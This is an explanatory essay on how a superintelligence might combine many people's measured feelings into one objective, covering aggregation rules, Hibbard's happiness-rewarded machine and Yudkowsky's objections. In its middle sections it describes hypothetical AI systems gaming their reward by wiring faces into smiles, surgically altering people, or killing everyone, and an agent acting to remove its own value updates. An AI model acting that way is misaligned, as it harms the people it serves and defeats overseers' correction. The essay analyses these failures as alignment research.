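# Aggregating many people's affective signals into one objective for a superintelligence

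## From one person's feeling to a single number for everyone

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. One proposal for making such a system safe is to have it measure how people feel, combine the measurements into a single number, and maximize that number. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a version of this in 2002. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded by asking what criterion the machine would use to tell that it had produced more happiness.

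Yudkowsky's question concerns measurement. Even if engineers answered it and the machine could read every person's feelings without error, it would still have to turn some eight billion readings into one number. There are many ways to do that, and they can rank the same two outcomes differently even when only three people are involved.

### Affect and its signals

Affect is the general word for feelings and emotional states. Following a framework from the psychologist James Russell, *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* distinguishes emotions, which are about a particular event, person or situation, from moods, which last longer and need not be about anything. Both vary in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person feels. For example, distress and anger combine high arousal with displeasure, while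 calm combines low arousal with pleasure.

Valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, is the dimension that matters most for a machine meant to make people happy. It is separate from what the experience is about, so a toothache and a rejection letter can be equally unpleasant. *Conscious experience and emotion* holds that a person is always in some affective state, even if it is neutral, so in principle there is something to measure at every waking moment.

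A machine receives affective signals, which are measurements that someone treats as evidence of a person's valence, meaning how good or bad they feel. No instrument measures valence directly. Researchers use four main kinds of affective signal.

Self-report is the oldest kind of affective signal. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of its guidelines for national statistics offices, recommends asking people how happy they felt yesterday on a scale from 0 to 10. On this scale 10 means that the person felt happy "all of the time", so the answer measures how much of the day they felt happy, not how strongly they felt it. Someone who was mildly content all day should answer 10, while someone who was ecstatic for an hour and not happy for the rest of the day should answer 1 or 2.

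A machine can collect facial expressions and tone of voice without asking. The standard tool for the face is the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression into muscle movements such as "cheek raiser" and "lip corner puller" and grades the intensity of each from trace to maximum. The system contains no emotion words, so a coder or a program infers happiness from raised cheeks afterwards. Clark, Kessinger and colleagues (2020), in *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, reviewed 55 studies that used the system to gauge reactions to consumer products and found that 53% never checked the inferred feeling against any other measure.

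According to *Read My Face*, bodily measures such as heart rate and sweating go with arousal, while facial reactions follow valence. A racing pulse alone therefore doesn't show whether a person is thrilled or terrified. Brain activity, recorded by scanner or scalp electrodes, raises a similar difficulty. Clark and colleagues describe a proposal by the neuroscientist Richard Davidson that a well-known left–right difference in frontal activity reflects whether a person is inclined to approach or withdraw, not the valence of whatever provoked the reaction.

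The four kinds of signal agree only loosely, and psychologists have no gold standard for settling the differences. Whoever chooses how to measure feeling therefore decides part of what the superintelligence will maximise.

### Feelings, preferences and judgements about a life

An affective signal is evidence of how a person feels, which is easily confused with what they want. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) illustrates the difference with a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. The left one gives him an electric shock each time he removes the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His choices reveal what economists call decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, and this is equal for both toasters. His experienced utility, meaning how good or bad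 things feel as they happen, is lower with the left one. A machine that learned from his choices would have no basis for discarding the faulty toaster.

A judgement about one's life differs from a current feeling. The OECD's main question is how satisfied people are with life as a whole "these days", and it tells interviewers that the aim is a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state. The companion chapter, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), treats life evaluation, affect and the sense that one's activities are worthwhile as distinct components, each with its own value.

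The evidence is mixed on how much people's daily feelings diverge from their evaluations of their lives. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites an analysis of a Gallup survey in the United States, in which higher income above about $75,000 a year went with better life evaluations but not with better daily feelings. A later study that sampled people's experience found no such ceiling. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, reports that richer economies score higher on both measures, and suggests that some earlier studies found weak results because they measured affect crudely. The two may therefore move together more than the $75,000 figure suggested, but they still measure different things, and a machine that maximises one would not necessarily protect the other.

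### Objectives and optimisers

An objective is the quantity that a machine works to make as large as possible. Economists and decision theorists call such a measure a utility function. An optimiser searches its available actions for the ones that raise its objective most. A program that rearranges a school timetable to reduce clashes is a weak optimiser, because it can only move lessons around. A powerful optimiser searches very many actions, including very unusual ones.

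The unusual actions cause the trouble. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, collect examples that include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical machine, which is given the goal "make us smile" and paralyses human faces into permanent grins. A timetable program could not find that solution, but a system with enough reach could, and it would have no reason to reject it if its objective were a count of smiles. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) makes the general point that an objective only approximates what its designers want, but that approximation is the machine's entire goal.

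*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives this a mathematical form. A human cares about a set of attributes of the world, but a powerful robot's objective depends on only a few of them. All the attributes draw on a shared limit on what is feasible. Once the robot reaches that limit, it can raise an attribute in its objective only by lowering another attribute, and lowering the ones left out of the objective doesn't reduce its score.

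To compare actions it has not yet taken, an optimiser needs predictions of how people would feel, as well as readings of how they feel now. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built a small version of such a predictor in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, and the researchers trained language models to give each scenario a score that reproduced the ranking. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) does something similar with video. The scenario dataset contains about 23,000 pairs. Workers ranked the scenarios from the standpoint of a typical person from the United States, and the researchers discarded the sets on which workers substantially disagreed. The resulting score is therefore for one imaginary average person and contains no information about how real people differ. Anyone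 who uses it as an objective is combining people's feelings without an explicit rule for doing so.

### One formula, several choices

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many people's signals into one number. Most of the rules that people have proposed fit a single pattern:

W = w₁f(s₁) + w₂f(s₂) + … + wₙf(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the signal from the first person, f is a function applied to every signal before adding, w₁ is the weight on the first person, and n is the number of people. Setting every weight to 1 and choosing an f that leaves the signals unchanged gives the total rule. Dividing that total by n gives the average rule.

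Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, score 9, 7 and 2 out of 10 under policy P, and 6, 7 and 4 under policy Q.

| Rule | P (9, 7, 2) | Q (6, 7, 4) | Higher under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 18 | 17 | P |
| Average | 6 | 5.67 | P |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | Q |
| Sum of square roots | 7.06 | 7.10 | Q |

Ben scores 7 under both policies, so he doesn't affect the comparison. Moving from P to Q lowers Ana's score by three points and raises Chen's by two, so the total is higher under P. The average must agree with the total here because both policies cover the same three people. The two rules can disagree only when the number of people changes. The minimum is the score of the worst-off person, who is Chen under both policies, so it is higher under Q. Philosophers call ranking outcomes by the minimum "maximin". Maximin is not a sum, so it falls outside the formula, though the formula comes close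 to it when the function f curves sharply enough.

The square root is a milder example of such bending. It is concave, so a gain at a low level counts for more than an equal gain at a high level. Ana's fall from 9 to 6 takes 0.55 off the sum of square roots, and Chen's rise from 2 to 4 adds 0.59, so the sum is slightly higher under Q. If Chen reached only 3.8 under Q, the sum would be higher under P.

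The disagreement in this example comes entirely from choices that the formula leaves open, not from mistakes in arithmetic or misread feelings.

One question is whom to count. Without Ana, the total is higher under Q, by 11 to 9. Every real proposal limits whom it counts. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI maximise the summed reward functions of "all known individuals". (A reward function scores how well things go for an agent; it need not measure affect.) Taken literally, this sum gives no weight to anyone the AI doesn't know about.

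The scale is another choice, since adding the scores takes for granted that a point on Ana's scale is worth a point on Chen's.

Setting every weight to 1 determines how much one person's points count against another's, just as any other setting does, even though it can look like declining to choose. If Chen's weight rises above 1.5 while the others stay at 1, the weighted total is higher under Q, because Chen's two points now outweigh Ana's three. A designer might raise a weight because a person is in greater need or merely because that person's sensor is more reliable, and either way the effect on the total is the same.

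The function f need not be smooth. For life satisfaction, the OECD recommends that statistics offices publish, alongside the mean, the share of people who score 4 or less. If an engineer told a machine to minimize that share, P and Q would tie, because Chen scores 4 or less in both, and Chen's climb from 2 to 4 would count for nothing. The square root works only for scores of zero or more, which rules out any scale that marks suffering with negative numbers.

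The last choice is the stretch of time that each person's signal covers. Ana's score of 9 already compresses many moments into one number, and Kahneman and colleagues show how much the method matters. They describe patients in a Toronto hospital who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and afterwards rated the total pain. The average of the worst moment and the final moments predicted those ratings well (a correlation of 0.67), while the length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes and varied widely, hardly mattered (0.03). In a larger trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came just before it, and patients who had it rated the whole procedure more favourably. A machine told to minimise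 remembered pain would therefore leave the instrument in, while one told to minimise pain added up moment by moment would take it out at once.

Kahneman and colleagues favour judging an episode by the sum of how it feels at each moment, with every moment counting equally. The formula in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness* covers all future time but multiplies reward by a discount factor for each step into the future. If that factor were 0.9, a point of reward ten steps ahead would count for about a third of a point now. For a system whose actions have effects over centuries, almost any discount applied at short intervals would give people in the far future negligible weight.

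### Bentham's calculus

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published the ancestor of these methods in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He values a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, and by whether it is likely to lead to further pleasures or pains. To judge an act, one adds up one person's pleasures and subtracts their pains, does the same for everybody else affected, and then takes the balance over the whole community. This is the total rule with equal weights. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the procedure strictly before every moral judgement; he thought it enough to keep it in view. Kahneman and colleagues revive his notion of utility more cautiously, writing that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

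### What changes when the system is powerful

A legislator guided by Bentham's sum can stop when the answer looks monstrous, but an optimiser compares far more options than P and Q and carries out whichever scores highest. This need not be alarming with a fixed group of people and a scale that stops at 10, because if the machine could bring everybody to 10, that outcome would come top under every rule in the table. The rules give different answers when one person's gain is another's loss, when the scale has no ceiling, or when the machine can change who there is to count. Aliman and Kester's list includes an example of this last case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, since nobody is then left to be unhappy. Better sensors would not prevent this. The question is therefore which choices of people, scale,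 weights, function and time period stay harmless when a very powerful system acts on them.

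## Proposals to reward machines for human happiness

### Jeremy, a program for Bentham's sum

In the mid-2000s the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote a small program called Jeremy that does Bentham's arithmetic. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The user enters the possible actions and the name of each person they would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and rates that result as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total.

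Suppose Dana and Eli are choosing between a concert and a picnic. Dana would very likely find the concert very pleasurable (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), and Eli is somewhat likely to find it somewhat displeasurable (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), so the concert scores 1.1. Dana would very likely find the picnic somewhat pleasurable (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), and Eli is somewhat likely to (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), so the picnic scores 1.3 and Jeremy recommends it. If the user changes the likelihood of Eli's displeasure at the concert to "not very likely" (0.2), the concert's score rises to 1.4 and Jeremy recommends the concert instead.

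The program Jeremy applies the total rule with everyone's weight set to 1. Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow this rule at least as well as a person, because it would calculate strictly, treat people impartially and consider every possible action. But Jeremy's user supplies the actions, the people and the guesses about pleasure. The program doesn't measure anyone's feelings, and it can't come up with an alarming action that the user hasn't entered.

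Researchers were discussing utilitarian machines at the time. AAAI (2005), an association of AI researchers, lists a paper on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism in the contents of its symposium on machine ethics. Jeremy's designers soon moved on because of problems with the utilitarian rule, not with the measurements. They report that most ethicists think the theory clashes with intuition, since it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their next program, MedEthEx, weighs several duties against one another, such as preventing harm and respecting a patient's autonomy, and learned how to do so from cases on which ethicists agree. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) later described Bentham's theory as "ideally suited to the task" of showing that a program could compute an answer to a moral dilemma, which is a much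 weaker claim than that the answer would be right.

### Hibbard's machine that reads faces and voices

Hibbard proposed a machine that would detect human happiness for itself, first in a 2001 magazine column and then in a book the following year. *Magical Categories*, by Yudkowsky, quotes the central passage, in which engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's facial expressions, voices and body language. They then hard-wire what those machines have learned into a much more capable machine, as its source of reward. This machine gains reward when people are happy and loses it when they are unhappy, and it learns by reinforcement, coming to repeat whatever earns reward and avoid whatever loses it. Hibbard hoped that its "primary, innate emotion" would be "unconditional love for all humans".

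The passage has the machine reinforced "when we are happy", but it doesn't give a rule for combining the happiness of everyone "we" covers. Hibbard later proposed a rule, which was at first maximin.

### The argument about smiling faces

Yudkowsky had objected to the plan by 2003. Hibbard (2003) quotes him in a mailing-list message as saying that a machine rewarded for the outward signs of happiness would be satisfied by a euphoria drug or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky added that the machine would appear to work while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

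Hibbard replied that a machine fixated on immediate reward would hardly count as intelligent. An intelligent machine, he argued, would build a model of the world and use it to predict the long-run effects of its actions. It would come to associate happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby who at first values warmth, milk and smiles and later develops a rich love for its mother. He also wrote that one of his own simple values is the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet it never occurs to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

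I think Hibbard's example, as he describes it, works against him. A man who valued only the sound would not object to the tape recorder, so Hibbard evidently values something that the sound is evidence of. His machine has no such further value unless somebody builds it in. A better model of the world helps the machine predict which actions lead to reward, but it doesn't change what the reward is for. Hibbard complained more fairly that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values concrete enough to build, and that guidelines that leave their central terms undefined let a designer read anything into them.

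In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) changed the target to people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction, because people who strive for immediate pleasure often fail to find happiness. The machine would also weigh distant rewards heavily, so that it didn't pander to people now in ways that would make them miserable later. Critics foresaw "huge numbers of smiling dolls", but Hibbard replied that it was absurd to think humans could recognise happiness more accurately than a superintelligence.

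The best-known version of the objection came the following year, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied, in another message headed *Re*, that this assumed a poor implementation. He argued that by the time engineers can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that outperforms present-day humans and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He also pointed to a redesign he had published in 2004, in which one set of learning processes keeps relearning what counts as a human and as happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Another set learns how to act and is rewarded according to the happiness the first set detects.

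*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's full answer, begins with a story that he admits may be a legend. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 of forest without. It sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it. The researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

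Hibbard's smile recogniser could go wrong in the same way. Suppose engineers train it on pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and of frowns, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. It later encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts the molecular faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them would both fit every training picture, as would many other rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to divide those forms into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. How the machine generalises determines which rule it learns. Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley isn't a smile because he already knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, would say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

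This shows only that the pictures don't rule out the machine learning the wrong rule. A good learning method might well generalise as people do in most cases. Hibbard is also surely right that a superintelligence could tell a doll from a person, but that ability doesn't determine the reward. In his 2001 plan, the reward comes from a hard-wired recogniser, which engineers train beforehand on examples they have thought of. The machine could identify an object as a doll and also predict that the recogniser will score it as a happy human. The plan is safe only if the recogniser never errs in the machine's favour on anything the machine can make, which is a much harder requirement than judging expressions better than humans do.

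Yudkowsky argues that rewarding a machine for human smiles would fail even if it recognised them perfectly. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was strong enough, he writes, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. He thinks the 2004 redesign fails in a similar way, because the machine could mass-produce things resembling programmers who agree that hydrogen atoms are happy, and hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

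### The error Hibbard conceded

Hibbard eventually withdrew the proposal, but for a reason other than the smiley faces. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) says that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He presents this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already described. He still considers the smiley-face claim mistaken, and adds that admitting the true error makes it moot.

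The smiley-face objection depends on a machine mistaking something else for a happy person, but the conceded error can occur without any such mistake. Suppose a machine can raise someone's satisfaction from 5 out of 10 to 7 by finding them a better job and treating their bad back, or to 10 by operating on their brain so that anything satisfies them. The machine would operate because that produces the higher satisfaction, and the 10 is real, so a perfect measurement would confirm it.

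Yudkowsky had been closer to this point than the note suggests. His examples of the euphoria drug (2003) and the permanently wired smile both involve a machine that alters real people to collect its reward. Hibbard continued to reject the part of the argument about dolls and pictures.

### A repair in two stages

The 2012 note refers readers to a new design that Hibbard had just published. Chapter 7 of his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), first released in 2014, describes the design at length. The chapter starts from the problem that a machine needs to be powerful to learn what people value, but a powerful machine is dangerous until it has learned this. Hibbard argues that people don't know their values well enough to write them down for the machine. He cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed women. The researchers sometimes secretly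 handed them the other photograph, and many of the men happily explained why they had picked it.

His solution is to separate the learning from the acting. The first agent only watches. It collects a history of people dealing with one another and with their surroundings, and then finds the model of the world that best accounts for it:

λ(h) = the model q for which P(h | q) × φ(q) is largest

Here h is the recorded history, P(h | q) is the probability that model q assigns to that history, and φ(q) is the weight q had before any evidence. The agent would learn little about how people respond to a machine's actions by watching alone, so Hibbard adds many surrogate agents, each of which converses with one person. The surrogates never communicate with one another, so none can build a model of society as a whole, knowledge he considers dangerous. He also gives a short proof that the first agent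 can't gain by reporting a false model. The agent's implicit score depends only on the model and on a history that was complete before the report, and the agent makes no predictions about what people will do with the report.

The second agent uses the model to predict the possible futures for each available action. It scores each future, weights the scores by probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected total over time. Its choices therefore depend on how it scores futures.

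Hibbard considers but rejects the obvious method, which is to ask the people in the model (equation 7.8). The agent would run the model forward, ask the simulated version of each person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and average the answers. Hibbard rejects this because it repeats his earlier mistake. The people who give the ratings live in the future that the agent is shaping, so the agent can raise the average by altering them.

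Equation 7.11 changes who does the rating:

u(z′) = Σ u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) / |D|, summed over every person d in the list D

In this formula, z′ is one possible future in full detail, h_d(z′) is what happens to person d in that future, and |D| is the number of people on the list. The term u_d(h_x) is d's values at the end of another history, h_x. These values can therefore come from a time far from the future they are used to judge. Hibbard sets h_x to the history recorded so far, so that people judge the future by their present values.

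To get such a rating, the agent links two copies of the model, one containing a simulated person as they are today and the other containing the future world. The agent shows the person the sights and sounds of that world over a short interval. The person steers the view to explore it until they give a number between 0 and 1.

An example with invented ratings shows the difference this makes. Suppose the agent can either improve medicine and housing or operate on three people to make them content with anything.

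| Who rates the future | Better medicine and housing | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| The people living in it (equation 7.8) | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6; average 0.70 | 1, 1, 1; average 1.00 |
| The same people as they are today (equation 7.11) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7; average 0.70 | 0.1, 0, 0.2; average 0.10 |

The agent operates on people under equation 7.8. It gains nothing by doing so under equation 7.11, because surgery raises only the ratings people give afterward, and the agent now uses values from a record that ended before it acted. Hibbard illustrates a related problem with a man who looks at a syringe and considers a future as an addict. The man might inject the drug if he went by how satisfied the addict would be with it, but he goes by what he cares about now, which is his health, family, friends and work.

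Equation 7.11 removes the agent's incentive to change people's values merely to get higher ratings from them. The agent may still change people for other reasons. For example, curing severe depression alters a person, and the agent has good reason to do it if people today rate that future highly.

### Where the repair is weaker

The argument holds for each decision on its own. But people's values change, and Hibbard says that we would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve our old values. He therefore has the agent periodically relearn the model and everyone's values. After an update, the agent consults people it has already influenced. As a safeguard, he makes the updates part of the agent's definition, so the agent doesn't choose them to raise its score. But a machine that ranks futures by today's ratings may predict that an update will make it work towards something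 else, and Hibbard acknowledges that it might act to remove the updates. He offers the two-stage design as one approach to this problem and, in the following chapter, an agent that models itself as a better one.

The tour of the future is also a weak point. Hibbard accepts that seeing a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects that people in the aggregate would still give catastrophes low ratings. That seems right for visible catastrophes, but a powerful optimiser searching for the highest ratings will favour futures whose faults don't show on a short visit. Hibbard also says that this universe doesn't have enough resources to compute his equations exactly, so the ratings will be approximate in any case.

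### From feelings to evaluations

At this stage the machine asks simulated people to rate a future they view from outside, instead of measuring how people feel. They may answer out of self-interest or concern for others, and simulated parents or guardians answer for small children. A future in which everyone lies in a blissful stupor would score very well on any affective signal but could score close to zero here. Conversely, someone who dreads old age may give a low rating to years they would enjoy. In the terms of Kahneman and colleagues, Hibbard has moved from experienced utility towards decision utility. The repair requires this shift because the agent can tamper with the future people whose experience it would otherwise measure.

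Hibbard now aggregates people's values explicitly, by averaging them. He concedes that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values", but defends the average on practical grounds. He argues that if nobody combines people's values, a powerful machine can serve only one person, who becomes a dictator. He also thinks averaging over many people smooths out the inconsistencies in how each of them rates things. Everyone's values are normalised to the same range, from 0 to 1, which he likens to "one person, one vote". He later prefers a concave version of the rule to the plain average. He starts with a fixed list of the people alive when the second agent begins to act.

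### Starting from the brain

Other researchers have looked to the brain for evidence of what people value, but have left open how to combine many people's values. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), draw on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion. Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who named the field, described seven emotional systems that mammals share in evolutionarily old parts of the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay suggest that human values are roughly the result of human thought and thousands of years of culture building on mammalian foundations like these. A machine that infers people's values from their behaviour could use these foundations as its starting assumption.

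Such an assumption is useful because the same behaviour can have many explanations. A machine that observes a father getting up at three in the morning for a crying baby might infer that he values the baby or that he values silence. If it starts from the assumption that mammals care for their young, it will favour the first explanation. But the assumption only covers what people have in common. It includes no rule for weighing one person's fear against another person's play, and Sarma and Hay don't propose maximising any sum.

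More recent proposals would train AI systems on brain recordings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, reviews several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to fine-tune a model on brain data so that it learns to process problems as people do, as well as to reach similar answers. Another is to work out the brain's own training objectives, including its internal rewards. Only the second comes close to an affective signal, and the roadmap treats it as a research question, not as a quantity for a superintelligence to maximise. Engineers could still introduce an aggregation rule without intending to. If they trained one reward model on pooled recordings from many people, its score would blend those recordings, and unless the engineers corrected for it, someone who had spent forty hours in the scanner would count for more than someone who had spent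 two.

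## What each rule assumes about comparing people

When Hibbard averages the ratings of everyone on his list, he counts a tenth of a point from one person the same as a tenth of a point from another. But people may use the scale differently. If Chen learned as a child to keep high numbers for extraordinary days, his 4 might describe the same feeling as someone else's 8.

We can test a rule by converting one person's scores to another scale and checking whether the rule still ranks the policies in the same order. If the order changes, the rule depends on a comparison between people that the scores don't supply.

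### Which changes of scale alter the ranking

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chen scored 9, 7 and 2 under policy P and 6, 7 and 4 under policy Q, so P ranked higher by total score and Q ranked higher by maximin.

If an engineer doubles Chen's scores to 4 and 8, the totals become 20 for P and 21 for Q, so Q overtakes P. If the engineer instead adds 6 to Chen's original scores, making them 8 and 10, both totals rise by 6 and P stays ahead by one point. But the lowest score is now Ben's 7 under P and Ana's 6 under Q, so maximin switches from Q to P.

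With a fixed population, ranking policies by their total depends only on how much each person gains or loses between them. It therefore needs unit comparability, meaning that a one-point change is worth the same for everyone, but it doesn't matter where each person's scale starts. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of deciding which friend should get a spare concert ticket. The natural question is which friend would enjoy the concert most, and answering it doesn't require knowing which friend is happier overall.

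Maximin needs level comparability, meaning that the same score stands for the same level of feeling in everyone, because applying it requires identifying the worst-off person. It doesn't use the size of any gain. If the engineer squares everybody's scores, the minimum is 4 under P and 16 under Q, so maximin still chooses Q.

The sum of square roots needs both kinds of comparability. Halving Chen's scores puts P ahead, by 6.65 to 6.51, and so does adding 6 to them, by 8.47 to 8.26. Even adding 6 to everyone's scores puts P ahead, by 10.31 to 10.23, although this changes no comparison between people. The square root curves most sharply near zero, so anyone who uses it must also decide which level of feeling counts as zero.

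Totals also need a common zero point when the population varies between policies. Suppose that under a policy T the three score 6, 6 and 3, and a fourth person, Dev, exists and scores 2. The total is 17, below the 18 under P. Adding 2 to every score raises the total to 25 under T but only to 24 under P, so the choice of zero can change which policy ranks higher, and therefore whether the rule favors Dev existing.

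| Rule | Changes that never alter its ranking | A change that can |
|---|---|---|
| Total, same people | Adding a different constant to each person's scores; multiplying everyone's by one positive number | Doubling one person's scores |
| Maximin | Any order-preserving change made to everyone's scores alike | Adding a constant to one person's scores |
| Sum of square roots | Multiplying everyone's scores by one positive number | Adding a constant to everyone's scores |
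| Total, varying people | Multiplying everyone's scores by one positive number | Adding a constant to everyone's scores |

These conditions partly depend on each other. Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts comparisons of levels between people, and also thinks the sizes of gaps on each person's own scale are meaningful, has to accept comparisons of one person's gaps with another's. Suppose Ana at 4 feels as good as Chen at 2, and Ana at 8 feels as good as Chen at 4. A four-point rise for Ana then equals a two-point rise for Chen, so each of his points is worth two of hers. If each person's points are evenly spaced, that ratio holds across both scales. An engineer therefore can't choose maximin on the grounds that the sizes of different people's gains can't be compared, unless the signals only rank each person's feelings from worse to better.

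### Doubts about comparing minds

Even Bentham doubted that different people's happiness could be added together. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him as writing that one man's happiness will never be another man's, and that one might as well add "20 apples to 20 pears".

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons gave a more exact reason for doubt. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he supposes that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. He argues that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were in the same ratio in all directions. Someone whose pleasures and pains were all a thousand times stronger would still make the same trade-offs between them, so their choices would look the same. But multiplying all of one person's scores by a thousand, like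 doubling Chen's, can change which option has the highest total.

Economists nevertheless went on comparing people when they discussed taxes. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, they reasoned that a person gets less from each extra dollar as their income rises, and concluded that a dollar is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man. Taking from the rich to give to the poor would then raise total utility. The British economist Lionel Robbins objected that the first claim concerns one person at different incomes, so applying it to two people requires an interpersonal comparison, which he regarded as an ethical judgement and not a finding of economic science.

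According to an article on Mises Wire that supports banning such comparisons from welfare economics, Robbins did not call them meaningless in his 1938 comment on the dispute. Readers often assume he did. In the opening of that comment, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he calls the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender". A legislator can make the ethical judgement and then use economics to work out what follows from it. A machine that adds affective signals needs the same judgement from its designers.

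Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the comparisons that Robbins excluded from economic science. He uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If one such step were worth the same in everyone, it would give a common unit. But a person who notices finer differences would then have more steps between misery and joy, and would count for more in the total. That is right only if a barely noticeable improvement matters equally to everyone, which counting steps doesn't show.

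### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi thinks that critics have exaggerated the difficulty, at least for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. His method begins from the fact that people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same resources because they differ in genetic make-up, education and experience. He writes this as

U = V(A, R)

where A is a person's position, meaning the resources available to them, and R lists the psychological characteristics that explain how they respond to it. Because R contains everything that makes people respond differently, the function V is the same for everyone. To compare Ana with Chen, an observer doesn't ask how it would feel to have Chen's job and income. The observer asks how it would feel to have them with Chen's upbringing, temperament and tastes.

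Nobody knows V, so people have to rely on their own rough estimates. Harsanyi expects them to make significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He also admits that if people said they adored a very esoteric kind of abstract art that did not move him, he might have no way to tell whether they enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves.

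Harsanyi also argued for adding people's utilities by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be Ana, Ben or Chen. The observer would expect a score of 6 under P and 5.67 under Q, and so would choose P. But the calculation assumes that the observer already knows how being Ana at 6 compares with being Chen at 4. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that this model can't compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that several recent models share the shortcoming.

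### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gives another argument for adding, based on a theorem about lotteries. It uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's measure of utility. Suppose Ana's worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1. If an ordinary day is as good for her as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the ordinary day gets 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so multiplying all her numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, gives a scale that describes her equally well.

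Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises for a fixed population:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
- Each person's ranking of lotteries, by how good they are for that person, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

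These premises imply that the overall ranking matches a sum of everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, provided somebody picks the right scale for each person. The result is striking because none of the premises involves addition.

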